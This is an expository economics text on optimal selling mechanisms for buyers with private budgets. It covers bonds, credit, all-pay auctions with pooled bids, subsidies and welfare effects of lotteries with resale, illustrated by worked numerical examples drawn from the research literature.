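Charging the poor more is useful if they tend to value the good more highly. Che and Gale give an extreme case, in which the valuation v is uniform between 0 and 1 and the budget is always 2 − v. Every budget is at least 1 and no valuation exceeds 1, so every buyer can afford to pay their valuation. Without a bond, the seller does best with a price of ½, which earns ¼ on average. With a bond, the seller can set the price at 2 minus the bond. A larger bond lowers the price, so a buyer with budget b posts all of b and pays 2 − b, which is exactly their valuation. The seller earns the average valuation, ½, and buyers get no surplus.

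Budgets matter in this example only because they reveal valuations. As in any sale, a buyer with a high valuation would like to pretend to have a low one, but that would require showing a larger budget than the buyer has.

In Che and Gale's second example, a buyer values the good at 1 or 2. Half of buyers are poor, with a budget of 1.5, and half are rich, with a budget of at least 2. Two thirds of poor buyers value the good at 2, but only one third of rich buyers do.

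| Valuation | Budget | Probability | Without a bond | With a bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1/6 | pays 1 for the good | pays 0.5 for half a chance |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1/3 | pays 1 for the good | pays 1.5 for the good |
| 1 | 2 or more | 1/3 | pays 1 for the good | pays 1 for the good |
| 2 | 2 or more | 1/6 | pays 1 for the good | pays 1 for the good |
| Average revenue | | | 1 | 13/12 |

Without a bond, no menu earns more than a single price of 1. With a bond, the seller charges 1 to buyers who prove that they have at least 2, and lets everyone else choose between paying 1.5 for the whole good and 0.5 for a one-half chance of getting it. Poor buyers with the high valuation are willing to buy the whole good because either offer gives them a surplus of 0.5. Rich buyers have no reason to hide their money, since the poor get worse terms. This menu earns 13/12, the most that a seller who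 knew each buyer's budget could earn, so here the bond recovers everything that the seller loses by not knowing budgets.

With two valuations and two budgets, the seller prefers to charge a group of buyers the high price rather than the low one if the share with the high valuation, multiplied by that valuation, exceeds the low valuation. A bond raises revenue exactly when this condition holds for the poor (⅔ · 2 is more than 1), fails for the rich (⅓ · 2 is less than 1), and the poor can pay more than the low valuation. A seller who is wrong about these shares can lose revenue by using a bond. If two thirds of rich buyers and one third of poor buyers have the high valuation, the same bond scheme earns 0.92, less than the 1 earned by a single price of 1.

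### Why a bond is worthless when the rich are keener

In the general case, where Che and Gale again assume falling marginal revenue, the best mechanism with a bond still starts from a single price curve. Every buyer who cannot afford the whole good on that curve faces the same terms, because the seller gains nothing by quoting worse terms to the poorest of them. If the seller moves a poor buyer onto the terms of a somewhat richer one who also runs out of money, then at any total payment, a further increase in the probability of getting the good costs the poor buyer no more than before. The poor buyer therefore spends at least as much as they used to.

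Buyers who can afford the whole good face the same price curve, but with a ceiling on the price per unit of probability. The ceiling is the best single price for buyers with that budget, adjusted so that it never rises with the budget. In the example with two valuations, the price per unit is 1 for the first half of the probability and 2 for the second half, so the whole good costs 1.5. The ceiling for rich buyers is 1, so they pay 1 for the whole good.

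Now suppose that richer buyers tend to have higher valuations. Che and Gale express this as the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that for any two valuations, the likelihood of the higher one relative to the lower one does not fall as the budget rises. The best single price then rises with the budget or stays level. The seller would like the ceiling to rise too, but rich buyers would respond by posting a smaller bond. The best permitted ceiling is therefore the same for all budgets. It equals the price of the last slice on the curve, so it never takes effect, and every buyer faces the curve that the seller would have chosen without a bond.

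The result depends on which lie costs the seller money. A bond stops poor buyers from posing as rich, but they have no reason to do so when the seller wants to charge the rich more. In that case the seller loses money when rich buyers pose as poor, which a bond doesn't prevent.

Independent valuations and budgets satisfy the property as a borderline case. In the earlier example where both are uniform between 0 and 1, a seller earns 0.193 with the best curve and 0.208 if she knows the budget. A bond does not narrow that gap, because the better-informed seller gains by charging the lower of ½ and the budget, a price that rises with the budget. Che and Gale suggest that some sellers may ask for no proof of funds for this reason, or because proof may be ineffective if a buyer can borrow the money for the deposit.

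### How long the menu can become

In *The Optimal Mechanism for Selling to a Budget-Constrained Buyer: The General Case*, Devanur and Weinberg (2017) drop the assumption of falling marginal revenue and allow any relation between valuations and budgets. They keep the assumption that buyers cannot overstate their budgets, which a seller could enforce by requiring a bond or, as they also note, by charging the full reported budget with a small probability. They prove that with k possible budgets, the richest buyer's menu needs at most 3·2^(k−1) − 1 offers, not counting the option of buying nothing. With falling marginal revenue, k offers are enough, so for ten budgets the limit drops from 1,535 to 10.

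Their proof builds the menus in order, from the poorest buyers to the richest, and each menu starts from the previous one because richer buyers can always fall back on it. An example shows how one offer can turn into two. Suppose that the poorest buyers can get the good for 10 and have no other offer. Among the next-richest buyers, two thirds value the good at 14 and one third at 8. The seller would like to charge them 14, which would earn 9.33 on average, but they would post the smaller bond and pay 10. That leaves these choices:

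- A price of 10 sells only to those who value the good at 14 and earns 6.67.
- A price of 8 sells to everyone and earns 8.
- A price of 10 for the good, together with a two-thirds chance of getting it at a price of 8 payable only on winning, earns 8.44.

In the last case, low-valuation buyers take the lottery. High-valuation buyers get a surplus of 4 from either offer, so a slight discount on the outright price should lead them to buy the good outright. Marginal revenue is not falling here. A price of 10 is worse than both 8 and 14, and the lottery lets the seller in effect mix those two prices with an average of 10.

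The new lottery is added at the valuation where buyers switch from one offer to the next, here from buying nothing to paying 10. A menu with m offers has m such switching points. The seller may want a new lottery at each, and perhaps one more offer at the top with a higher chance of getting the item than all the others, so the next menu can have up to 2m + 1 offers. The poorest buyers' menu has at most two, as with a known budget, so the limits are 2, 5, 11, 23 and so on, which is the formula above. When marginal revenue is falling, the seller gains nothing from lotteries at the switching points, and each budget adds at most the one offer at the top.

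These numbers are upper limits, and a particular distribution may need far fewer offers. The theorem does not establish how much revenue the seller would lose by omitting most of them.

### What the duality method shows

Devanur and Weinberg use duality, a way of proving that a mechanism is optimal by finding an upper limit on revenue that the mechanism reaches.

1. They attach a multiplier, a number that is zero or positive, to each truth-telling constraint and each budget constraint. They then let the seller break the constraints, but add to the seller's revenue each constraint's slack times its multiplier. A mechanism that obeys the constraints has no negative slack, so the seller's best result in this looser problem is at least as high as the best true revenue. Any set of multipliers therefore gives an upper limit.
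2. In the looser problem nothing restricts the payments. The upper limit is infinite unless the terms that involve each payment cancel out. They cancel when the multipliers form a flow: each type starts with its own probability, receives more from the types that might imitate it, and passes the total on to the types that it might imitate.
3. Once the payments have cancelled, what remains is the sum over all types of the type's probability, its chance of winning and a virtual value, which is the valuation corrected for the flow. This plays the same part as Myerson's virtual valuation. The seller gives the good for certain to types with a positive virtual value and never to types with a negative one. Only types with a virtual value of exactly zero can face a lottery.
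4. The lowest of all the upper limits equals the best true revenue, by a general theorem on linear programs.

Earlier proofs of this sort started from guesses at the best multipliers and mechanism, then checked that they matched. With several budgets, Devanur and Weinberg expected the algebra to be a "complete nightmare". They instead describe a few small changes to the multipliers that can never raise the upper limit. One of them pools neighbouring valuations whose virtual values are in the wrong order. There must then be a best set of multipliers that none of these changes would improve, and its properties are enough to show that a menu of the form described above reaches the limit. The method establishes the form of the best menu but not its prices, so a seller would have to solve the linear program numerically for a particular distribution.

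Above a certain budget, buyers can afford the whole good, so their budgets no longer limit them and the problem becomes identical to the FedEx problem, which Amos Fiat and colleagues solved in 2016. In that problem, each customer has a private value for a delivery and a private deadline. If the shipper always delivers exactly at the reported deadline, customers gain nothing by reporting one that is too late, just as a bond prevents buyers from reporting a budget that is too high. Customers can still report a deadline that is too early, so those with later deadlines must get terms at least as good as those with earlier ones.

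### Gains without limit, and revenue that falls as buyers get richer

The bond raises revenue by a twelfth in one of Che and Gale's two examples and doubles it in the other. Carbajal and Mu'alem show that the factor can be arbitrarily large when richer buyers tend to have lower valuations. Their construction has k equally likely types, where type i has a valuation of 1/i and a budget of 1 + i/k. Valuations fall from 1 to 1/k while budgets rise from 1 + 1/k to 2, so every buyer can afford to pay their full valuation.

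Without a bond, a price of 1/i sells to the i types with the highest valuations, a share i/k of buyers, and earns 1/k whatever i is. No menu does better. With a bond, the seller charges 1/i to a buyer who posts 1 + i/k. Posting less would raise the price, and posting more is impossible, so each type pays its whole valuation. Average revenue is

(1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k)/k.

The bond multiplies revenue by the sum in brackets, which grows without limit, but slowly, as k increases. The factor is 2.9 with 10 types and 5.2 with 100. A tenfold gain requires more than 12,000 types, each with its own budget, and the seller has to know exactly which valuation goes with which budget. The result rules out any general limit on how much a bond can raise revenue, but it does not suggest that large gains are common.

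It also shows how fragile such a scheme can be. With 100 types, the buyer who values the good at 1 has a budget of 1.01 and pays 1. If this buyer borrows 0.01 for the deposit, the price drops to ½, and if they borrow 0.99, it drops to 0.01. Carbajal and Mu'alem warn that a small bridging loan from friends or family could be enough. If every buyer borrowed enough to post 2, the seller would earn 0.01, the same as without a bond. The failure would be worse in Che and Gale's first example, where the price is 2 minus the bond. A buyer who borrows enough to post 2 gets the good for free, while a seller who ignored budgets would have earned ¼.

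When the seller requires a bond, revenue can also fall as buyers become richer. Carbajal and Mu'alem take the same k types and set every budget to 2 without changing the valuations, so no buyer has less money than before and most have more. All buyers can now post the same bond, so the seller learns nothing from it and revenue falls back to 1/k. With 100 types, revenue drops from 0.052 to 0.01.

They prove that this cannot happen without a bond if indifferent buyers choose the offer that pays the seller more. Without a bond, all buyers face the same menu, and a larger budget only adds offers with a higher price on winning. A buyer switches to one of these only if it also gives a higher chance of winning, so the expected payment goes up. With a bond, a larger budget moves the buyer to a different menu, possibly a cheaper one.

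Higher valuations alone cannot reduce revenue under a bond, because a keener buyer with the same budget faces the same prices and buys at least as much. Carbajal and Mu'alem find that keener buyers can reduce revenue under another simplification, which some researchers use because it also produces a linear program. A bond lets the seller ignore lies that overstate the budget. This other simplification guards against too many lies by requiring that no buyer prefer another type's deal, even one the buyer could not pay for.

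Suppose that 99 per cent of buyers have a valuation and a budget of 100, and the other 1 per cent have the same valuation but a budget of 1. Selling at 100 earns 99 on average and satisfies the strict rule, because the poor buyers would get no surplus at that price. Now suppose the poor buyers' valuation is 101. They would gain 1 from a purchase they cannot afford, so the offer breaks the rule. Together, the constraints for the two types imply that poor buyers must be at least as likely to win as rich ones, and that rich buyers cannot pay more than poor ones, who have only 1. The seller can do no better than charge everybody 1, so revenue falls from 99 to 1. A seller who guards only against lies that buyers can afford still earns 99, so the loss comes entirely from the researchers' simplification.

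### Lending as a way to separate buyers

A seller can also learn about budgets by offering credit. Che and Gale add a second period to the case of two valuations and two budgets. In that period, every buyer earns enough to pay up to the high valuation. They assume that the seller can lend at no cost, every buyer repays, and nobody minds waiting. The best loan terms depend on which buyers value the good more.

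In the first case, rich buyers are at least as likely as poor ones to have the high valuation, and both groups are likely enough to have it that the seller wants to charge everyone the high price. The seller does so and lends poor buyers the difference between the price and their budget, without interest. In the earlier example, the valuation is 2 or 5, the budget is 4 or at least 5, and the four combinations are equally likely. Without credit, the seller earns at most 7/3. With a price of 5 and an interest-free loan of 1 to poor buyers, the seller earns 2.5, as much as if no buyer were short of money.

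In the second case, high valuations are common among the poor and rare among the rich, as in the bond example, and the poor cannot afford even the low price. The seller sets the low price and charges heavily for credit. Suppose the valuations are 1 and 2, with the same probabilities as in the table, but the poor buyers' budget is ½. The seller charges 1 for the good and interest of 1 on a loan of ½. Rich buyers pay 1 in cash. Poor buyers with the high valuation pay ½ now and 1.5 later, for a total of 2, their whole valuation. Poor buyers with the low valuation do not buy. Average revenue is 7/6. Without loans, the seller could earn at most ¾, even if every buyer's budget were public.

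Paying in cash proves that a buyer has a large budget, so the seller needs no deposit or bank statement here. Only buyers short of cash take the loan, and these are the buyers the seller wants to charge more. Che and Gale compare this to credit plans at furniture and electronics stores, which often charge little or no interest for three or six months and a great deal afterwards. They present this as casual observation and do not test it.

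Outside lenders complicate both cases. In the second case, a credit-card company with no competitors could charge the same interest of 1 for the same loan of ½. If poor buyers with the low valuation are rare enough, or the poor buyers' budget is small enough, the seller's best response is still to charge everyone 1. Buyers pay the same amounts, but the lender keeps the interest. In the first case, an outside lender would not offer the loan if there were any risk of default. If one borrower in ten fails to repay, a lender who hands over 1 without interest gets back 0.9 on average and loses money. A seller who makes the same loan collects 4 in cash and an average of 0.9 later, for a good that the buyer could otherwise have bought for 4. Because the seller profits from the sale, it can lend on terms that a bank would refuse.

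### Hiring an agent with private wealth and ability

A principal who hires an agent to run a project has another reason to care about the agent's wealth. Effort is hard to observe, so the principal wants to motivate the agent with a large share of the profit. But the principal must then collect a payment in advance, which the agent can only make out of their wealth.

Lewis and Sappington (2000), in *Contracting with Wealth-Constrained Agents*, study a project owner who chooses among candidates who privately know their own wealth. The candidates post bonds, as Che and Gale's buyers do, but these bonds are nonrefundable. Candidates cannot post more than they have, and they would rather post less. The owner therefore has to reward larger bonds with a higher probability of running the project and, if that is not enough, a larger share of the profit.

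In *Optimal Contracting with Private Knowledge of Wealth and Ability* (2001), the agent's wealth and ability are both private. Lewis and Sappington find that the two act as perfect complements in setting the power of the incentive scheme, meaning how strongly the agent's pay depends on results. An agent can be sure of a more powerful scheme only if both are higher.

An example shows how one schedule of bonds can produce this pattern. Suppose the project's profit is ability times effort, and effort costs the agent half its square. An agent who keeps a share s of the profit then chooses an effort of s times their ability. Before paying any bond, an agent with ability 2 gains 2 from keeping the whole profit and ½ from keeping half. For an agent with ability 1, the gains are ½ and ⅛. Suppose also that the owner offers half the profit for a bond of 0.1 and the whole profit for a bond of 1.5, and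 that each agent has wealth of either 1 or 2.

- An agent with an ability of 2 and a wealth of 2 posts 1.5 and keeps the whole profit.
- An agent with an ability of 2 and a wealth of 1 would like to do the same but cannot afford it, so they post 0.1 and keep half. Their effort is 1 where it could have been 2.
- An agent with an ability of 1 and a wealth of 2 can afford the larger bond, but the whole profit is worth only ½ to them. They also post 0.1 and keep half, and most of their money stays idle.
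- An agent with an ability of 1 and a wealth of 1 makes the same choice.

The owner therefore cannot tell from the size of the bond whether an agent lacks ability or wealth. The three agents who post 0.1 look identical, although one is as able as the agent who runs the project on the best terms. The agent who lacks both would get the same contract with more ability alone or more wealth alone. Lewis and Sappington conclude that both wealth and ability are severely underused. In this example, the able agent with little wealth produces a profit of 2 at an effort cost of ½, a net gain of 1.5. With enough money to post the larger bond, the same agent would produce a net gain of 2.

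## Exact solution for competing bidders: an all-pay auction that pools some bids

A seller who faces one buyer can offer any chance of winning, but when several bidders compete for one good, a better chance for one means a worse chance for another. Pai and Vohra found the revenue-maximizing auction for one good and N risk-neutral bidders, each of whom privately knows both their valuation and their budget. It is an all-pay auction in which the seller treats bids slightly above a possible budget as if they equalled that budget.

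Each bidder's type comes from the same distribution. Valuations and budgets are independent, and there are finitely many possible budgets, all equally likely. The participation and budget constraints apply at the interim stage.

### Replacing the allocation rule with average chances

A full allocation rule specifies the winner for every combination of reports. With ten valuations, four budgets and five bidders, there are 40⁵ combinations, more than 100 million. Bidders do not know their rivals' types when they report, so they care only about their expected payment, p(v, b), and their chance of winning averaged over the rivals' possible types, a(v, b). Economists call the list of these average chances the reduced form of the auction. Here it has 40 entries, one for each pair of valuation and budget.

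The seller cannot choose the entries freely. Suppose there are two bidders with valuations uniform between 0 and 1. The seller cannot promise a certain win to everyone with a valuation above ½, because both bidders are above ½ a quarter of the time. At least one is above ½ three quarters of the time, so the good goes to such a bidder with probability at most ¾. Since each bidder is above ½ half of the time, the average chance of winning for a bidder above ½ is at most ¾ / (2 × ½) = ¾.

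Kim Border proved in 1991 that this kind of check is all the seller needs, provided that it covers every group of types. Let π(t) be the probability that a bidder has type t. A list of chances is feasible if and only if, for every group G,

N · Σ π(t)·a(t) over t in G ≤ 1 − (Σ π(t) over t not in G)ᴺ.

The left side is the probability that the good goes to a member of the group, and the right side is the probability that at least one bidder belongs to it. Any real auction must pass this test. Border showed that every list that passes comes from some real allocation rule.

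Forty types form about a trillion groups, but most of the checks are redundant. It is enough to check the groups made up of all types whose chance of winning is at or above some level, and there are at most 40 of these.

### Turning the problem into a linear program

The remaining difficulty is that the payments determine which false reports a bidder can afford to make. Pai and Vohra deal with this by restricting valuations to the whole numbers from 1 to some maximum.

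1. For each budget, they fix a cutoff, the lowest valuation at which a bidder with that budget spends all of it. They also fix the highest valuation at which richer bidders still pay no more than that budget. These numbers determine which lies are affordable, so the indicator in the truth-telling constraint disappears.
2. For each budget, the payments then follow from the chances of winning, as they do without budgets: p(v, b) = v·a(v, b) − [a(1, b) + … + a(v − 1, b)]. Revenue becomes the average of φ(v)·a(v, b), where φ is Myerson's virtual valuation. This is linear in the chances, and so are Border's inequalities, the budget equations and the rule that a higher valuation cannot lower the chance of winning.
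3. They solve this linear program by duality, with a multiplier for each constraint. The multiplier on a budget is its shadow price, η. Border's inequalities are easy to handle because they are nested. Each one adds the next-ranked types to the one before, so the multipliers can be found one at a time.
4. They make the steps between valuations smaller and smaller, and the solutions approach the optimum for continuous valuations.

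The solution sorts the types into ranks. The seller gives the good to a bidder in the highest rank present, choosing at random if there are several. This lets the seller turn each type's average chance of winning into an actual rule for choosing the winner.

### Two possible budgets

Suppose half the bidders are poor, with a budget of L, and half are rich, with a budget of H. A rich and a poor bidder with the same valuation must have the same chance of winning as long as the rich bidder pays less than L. Each could then afford the other's deal, so both must get the same surplus at every such valuation. Surplus grows with valuation at a rate equal to the chance of winning, so their chances of winning must also be the same. The seller therefore cannot handicap rich bidders at low valuations the way the budget-handicap auction does when budgets are public.

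As valuations rise, poor bidders reach their budget first, at a cutoff c_L. All poor bidders above it pay L and have the same chance of winning. Rich bidders reach their budget at a higher cutoff, c_H, and those above it all pay H. The optimal auction pools rich bidders whose valuations are between c_L and a third valuation, w, with the poor bidders who pay L, although these rich bidders have money left. Only rich bidders above w rank higher.

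Take two bidders with valuations uniform between 0 and 1 and budgets of 0.2 or 0.4. Pai and Vohra's conditions then reduce to four equations, where r is the lowest valuation that can win:

(1 + w)² = 2 + 2c_L² − (1 − c_H)²

r = ½ − ½(1 − c_H)² − (w − c_L)

L = c_L·(1 + w)/4 + r²/2

H = (c_L + w + c_H − c_L·w)/4 + r²/2

The solution is r ≈ 0.349, c_L ≈ 0.377, w ≈ 0.478 and c_H ≈ 0.682.

| Bidder | Chance of winning | Payment, win or lose |
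|---|---|---|
| Valuation below 0.349 | 0 | 0 |
| Valuation 0.349 to 0.377, rich or poor | 0.349 to 0.377 | 0.122 to 0.132 |
| Poor, valuation above 0.377 | 0.558 | 0.2 |
| Rich, valuation 0.377 to 0.478 | 0.558 | 0.2 |
| Rich, valuation 0.478 to 0.682 | 0.739 to 0.841 | 0.286 to 0.346 |
| Rich, valuation above 0.682 | 0.921 | 0.4 |

Expected revenue is about 0.343, compared with 0.417 if no bidder had a budget limit. If the seller could see every budget while the bidders still knew only their own, revenue would be about 0.348, so in this example the seller loses about 1.4 per cent by not knowing the budgets. Asking for proof of funds would not recover any of this loss, because no bidder would gain by overstating a budget in Pai and Vohra's solution.

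### Why some rich bidders join the poor

The extra pool arises because a budget changes the value of serving bidders with low valuations. As with a known budget, giving such a bidder a better chance of winning loosens the budget constraint on bidders with higher valuations who have the same budget and already spend all of it.

Below c_L, rich and poor bidders get the same chance, so a better chance there makes room under both budgets. The seller's gain from serving such a bidder, the adjusted virtual valuation, is

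φ(v) + (η_L + η_H)/f(v).

Just above c_L, the seller can change the chances of rich bidders without changing those of the poor, and this makes room only under H. The adjusted virtual valuation of these rich bidders is

φ(v) + 2η_H/f(v).

The factor of 2 appears because only half of bidders are rich, so the same gain comes from half as many people. Smaller budgets have larger shadow prices, so the adjusted virtual valuation drops at c_L even though the valuation is rising. In the example, η_L is about 0.252 and η_H is about 0.050, and the adjusted virtual valuation falls from 0.056 to −0.145.

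If the seller could ignore truth-telling, a bidder just below c_L would therefore rank ahead of a rich bidder just above it. But truth-telling requires that the chance of winning not fall as the valuation rises, so the best the seller can do is keep it constant. The pool extends from c_L to w, the valuation at which a rich bidder's adjusted virtual valuation has risen back to 0.056. With uniform valuations between 0 and 1, the pool's width, w − c_L, is exactly half the difference between the two shadow prices.

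The extra pooling in this interval raises revenue by only roughly 0.4 per cent here, from the about 0.342 earned by the best auction that ranks all rich bidders above c_L ahead of the poor. With more than two budgets, there is one such interval at each budget except the highest.

### Bidding in the all-pay auction

The seller does not need to ask bidders for their types. Everyone pays their own bid, and the highest bid above a reserve wins, except that any bid from L up to, but not including, L + δ counts as L. If no bid is higher, the seller draws the winner at random from the bidders in that range. In the example the reserve is 0.122 and δ is 0.086, so a bid of 0.25 is no more likely to win than a bid of 0.2.

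Without this rule, a rich bidder with a valuation of 0.45 would bid slightly more than 0.2 and beat every poor bidder. With it, the lowest bid that ranks ahead of the pool is 0.286, so no one bids between 0.2 and 0.286. Bidding 0.286 would give this bidder an expected surplus of 0.046, less than the 0.051 from bidding 0.2. A rich bidder with a valuation of 0.478 is indifferent between the two bids, and rich bidders with higher valuations prefer the higher bid.

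The good can therefore go to a rich bidder who values it at 0.4 when a poor bidder values it at 0.9. The interval lets the poor bidder win half of these contests, all of which the rich bidder would otherwise win. If the cutoff c_L stays fixed, a poor bidder who pays 0.2 wins with probability 0.558 with the interval, up from 0.533 without it.

An auction that maximizes the winner's expected valuation instead of revenue has the same structure but no reserve price. Pai and Vohra called the extra pooling surprising in that case because it sometimes gives the good to a bidder who values it less.

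### Why the seller should not hand out money

Pai and Vohra show that a seller who already runs the optimal auction cannot raise revenue by subsidizing poor bidders. Poor bidders put little competitive pressure on rich ones, which suggests that a subsidy might help, and Pai and Vohra cite earlier research in favour of subsidies. Ayres and Cramton argued that help for women and minority bidders in American spectrum auctions had raised revenue by making other bidders bid more aggressively. Zheng found that an auctioneer with access to cheaper funds than the bidders might gain by subsidizing some of them.

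The seller cannot subsidize only poor bidders, because rich bidders would claim to be poor. For any given rule about who wins, the requirement that bidders report truthfully determines their payments up to a constant, so any subsidy must be the same lump sum for everyone. Suppose the seller gives each bidder a small amount ε.

- The cost is ε per bidder.
- Every budget rises by ε, so revenue per bidder rises by at most ε times the sum of the shadow prices.
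- The sum of the shadow prices is at most 1 − F(c_L), the share of bidders with valuations above the lowest cutoff, and this is less than 1.

The seller therefore gets back less than it gives away in subsidies. In the example, the shadow prices add up to about 0.30, so each dollar of subsidy brings in at most 30 cents. A subsidy raises payments only from bidders who were already spending their whole budget, and many of the others would keep the money.

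Pooling helps poor bidders without this expense because it raises the chance of winning only for bidders who bid L, whereas a lump sum also goes to people who will never win. The result applies to a seller who wants revenue and to bidders with hard budgets. Subsidies might still help in an auction with a worse design, and the result does not cover a planner who cares about the bidders' welfare.

### Increasing densities

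Pai and Vohra keep the condition that the density of valuations never increases. They support it with an example in which two bidders have a known budget of ½ and valuations between 0 and 1 with F(v) = v², so the density is increasing. They start from Laffont and Robert's auction and pool a narrow band of valuations of width ε near 0.577, which frees ε³/6 of each bidder's budget. They then assume that the seller can use the freed money to separate a band of equal width from the bottom of the top pool.

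The second step is wrong because the bidders in that band were tied with everyone above them as well as with one another, so separating them takes much more money. The freed budget can separate only a band whose width is proportional to ε³. At the solution the shadow price of the budget is about 0.12, so the freed money is worth about 0.02ε³. Pooling the first band reduces revenue by ε³/3, so the change lowers revenue overall.

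This agrees with Bulatov and Severinov, whose argument removed the need for the extra assumption when budgets are known. The same argument appears to work for private budgets. The limit on the shadow prices that rules out subsidies also makes the adjusted virtual valuation rise between cutoffs whenever φ rises, whether the density increases or decreases.

### When the poor are the keener bidders

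The link between budgets and valuations matters more. Pai and Vohra don't need the two to be independent, only that, at any valuation, φ is no higher for richer bidders than for poorer ones. This holds when the rich tend to have higher valuations. If the poor tend to have higher valuations, φ can be higher for the rich, and the seller may want to serve a rich bidder ahead of a poor one with the same valuation. The high budget can then bind while the low one does not, and Pai and Vohra think a clean solution is probably not possible. This is also the case in which a bond could help a seller with a single buyer.

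A seller can still compute the optimal auction for a particular list of types. *Bayesian Optimal Auctions via Multi- to Single-agent Reduction* (2012) breaks the auction down into problems with one bidder each and writes the private-budget problem as a linear program by changing how bidders pay. If a bidder owes 2 on average and reports a budget of 5, the seller charges 5 with a probability of 40 per cent and nothing otherwise. The average payment is still 2, but a bidder with less than 5 cannot risk reporting 5. As with a bond, the seller then only has to prevent bidders from understating their budgets, which makes the constraints linear.

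### If losers do not pay

Sellers may be unwilling or unable to charge losers, and *Revenue Maximization and Ex-Post Budget Constraints* (2016) points out that charging them makes the all-pay auction violate ex-post individual rationality. In the example, a poor bidder pays 0.2 for a 55.8 per cent chance of winning. If only winners paid, the same expected payment would require a price of 0.36, far above the bidder's budget. The seller would have to lower the expected payment or raise the chance of winning, and it cannot raise everyone's chance.

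Pai and Vohra state that the optimal auction is then a first-price auction with a similar rule for choosing the winner, and that it earns strictly less revenue. If truth-telling must also be a dominant strategy, the optimal auction is a second-price auction with such a rule, and revenue is lower still. They do not calculate the size of either loss.

Without budgets, none of these restrictions would reduce the seller's revenue, since first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions can all reach Myerson's optimum. In *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers*, Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) show that Myerson's auction still maximizes revenue when buyers refuse any risk of a loss, cannot bid above their valuation, or cannot go into temporary debt. The seller cannot profit from these restrictions, even though they prevent buyers from telling some of the lies that an ordinary buyer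 could.

The theorem covers only "uncapped" constraints, which never stop an honest buyer from accepting a deal that is sure to leave them no worse off. Hard budgets can stop such a deal, so the theorem does not apply to them. For example, a buyer who values the good at 10 and has a budget of 5 would gain from paying 8 for it, but cannot. The loss from a ban on charging losers therefore comes from combining the ban with a limit on the total payment.

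### Bidders with different known budgets

Pai and Vohra assume that all bidders draw their budgets from the same distribution. When the seller knows in advance that one bidder is richer than another, most exact solutions assume that budgets are public. In Boulatov and Severinov's auction with three or more bidders, some bidders can share a cutoff while others have their own.

A common cutoff requires budgets that are close together, because the most the seller can do for richer bidders is to let them always win ties against poorer ones, which limits how much more they can pay. For three bidders with valuations uniform between 0 and 1 and budgets that add up to 0.6, the common cutoff would be about 0.404. It is possible only if

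- the richest bidder's budget exceeds the average of the other two by at most 0.289, and
- the average of the two richest exceeds the poorest bidder's budget by at most 0.218.

Budgets of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 meet both conditions, so all three bidders share a cutoff. With budgets of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the first condition fails. The richest bidder then has a cutoff of 0.409, and the other two share one of 0.387. With budgets of 0.275, 0.275 and 0.05, the second condition fails. The two rich bidders then share a cutoff of about 0.410, and the poor bidder has one of about 0.377. Bulatov and Severinov find that each possible grouping of three bidders is optimal for some range of budgets. With many bidders, a seller may have to try a large number of groupings to find the optimal one.

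Subsidies are also unprofitable here, even though the seller could now pay only the poorer bidder. In the earlier example of two bidders with budgets of 0.5 and 0.2, the shadow price of the smaller budget is (1 − 0.465)², or about 0.29, so a dollar given to the poorer bidder raises revenue by at most 29 cents.

Malakhov and Vohra solve the dominant-strategy version of the problem for two bidders, only one of whom has a budget limit. Suppose again that valuations are uniform between 0 and 1, that the unlimited bidder has a valuation of 0.8 and that the other has a budget of 0.3. If the limited bidder's valuation is at least 0.775, the seller gives this bidder 39 per cent of the good, or a 39 per cent chance of it, for the entire budget of 0.3. Giving the limited bidder more would bring in no more money, so the rest goes to the unlimited bidder, who can pay for it. When the limited bidder's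 budget is private but backed by a bond, Malakhov and Vohra show that the problem reduces to the one with a known budget.

Auctions with unequal bidders also need a different version of Border's condition, because the simple form above assumes that all types come from one distribution. For two bidders, *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) gives a test that compares their chances of winning. If each bidder's valuations are ranked from 0 to 1, and the good always goes to someone without a draw, a bidder at a given rank beats every rival below some other rank, so either bidder's chances determine the other's. Draws and unsold goods flatten or lower these chances, and the test checks that they do so consistently. *Reduced Forms* (2026) treats any number of bidders with different distributions. In both works a bidder's private information is a single number, so neither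 covers bidders who privately know both a valuation and a budget.

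## Welfare calculations: lotteries, resale and cash transfers

A government that hands out public land, flats or fishing rights may care more about who ends up with them than about revenue. Economists usually judge the outcome by total surplus, the sum of the recipients' valuations of the good. Payments only transfer money, so they don't change this sum. A mechanism is constrained efficient if it achieves the highest surplus that the truth-telling, participation and budget constraints allow.

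Most work on this problem assumes a very large population, so no single person affects the price and the planner knows exactly how many people of each type there are. Border's many feasibility conditions then reduce to the single condition that the chances of receiving the good add up to no more than the supply.

### Why a market price picks the wrong people

Suppose there is one unit of a good for every four people, nobody needs more than one, and valuations and budgets are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Without budget limits, a price of ¾ would clear the market, and the buyers' average valuation would be 0.875. With budget limits, only a share (1 − p)² of people are willing and able to pay p, so the price falls to ½ and the buyers' average valuation is 0.75. A unit goes to someone with a valuation of 0.55 and a budget of 0.6 but not to someone with a valuation of 0.95 and a budget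 of 0.4.

Allowing resale does not help, because everyone who holds a unit values it at ½ or more, and nobody without one is both willing and able to pay that much.

*Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents* (Che, Gale and Kim 2012, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2013) compares the market with two kinds of lottery. In both, the planner offers the good below the market price and draws winners at random from the applicants. If winners cannot resell, the lottery does worse than the market because it lets in people with lower valuations. In the example, a free lottery gives an average valuation of ½.

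If winners can resell, the lottery beats the market. Winners who value the good at less than the resale price r sell it, and the others keep it. The final owners are therefore people with valuations above r who either won the draw or can afford to pay r. With a free lottery, a quarter of people win, so r must satisfy

(1 − r)·[¼ + ¾·(1 − r)] = ¼,

which gives r ≈ 0.566. The average valuation of the owners is 0.783, and about a quarter of the goods belong to people who could not have paid the resale price.

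| Method | Lowest valuation among final owners | Average valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Free lottery, no resale | 0 | 0.500 |
| Market | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Lottery at a price of ¼, then resale | 0.547 | 0.774 |
| Free lottery, then resale | 0.566 | 0.783 |
| Market without budget limits | 0.750 | 0.875 |

The ranking holds generally when valuations and budgets are independent. If the resale price equaled the old market price, the people willing and able to pay it would use up the whole supply. Some poor lottery winners with high valuations also keep their units, so demand would exceed supply, and the resale price must be higher than the old market price. Everyone who ends up with a unit values it at more than the resale price.

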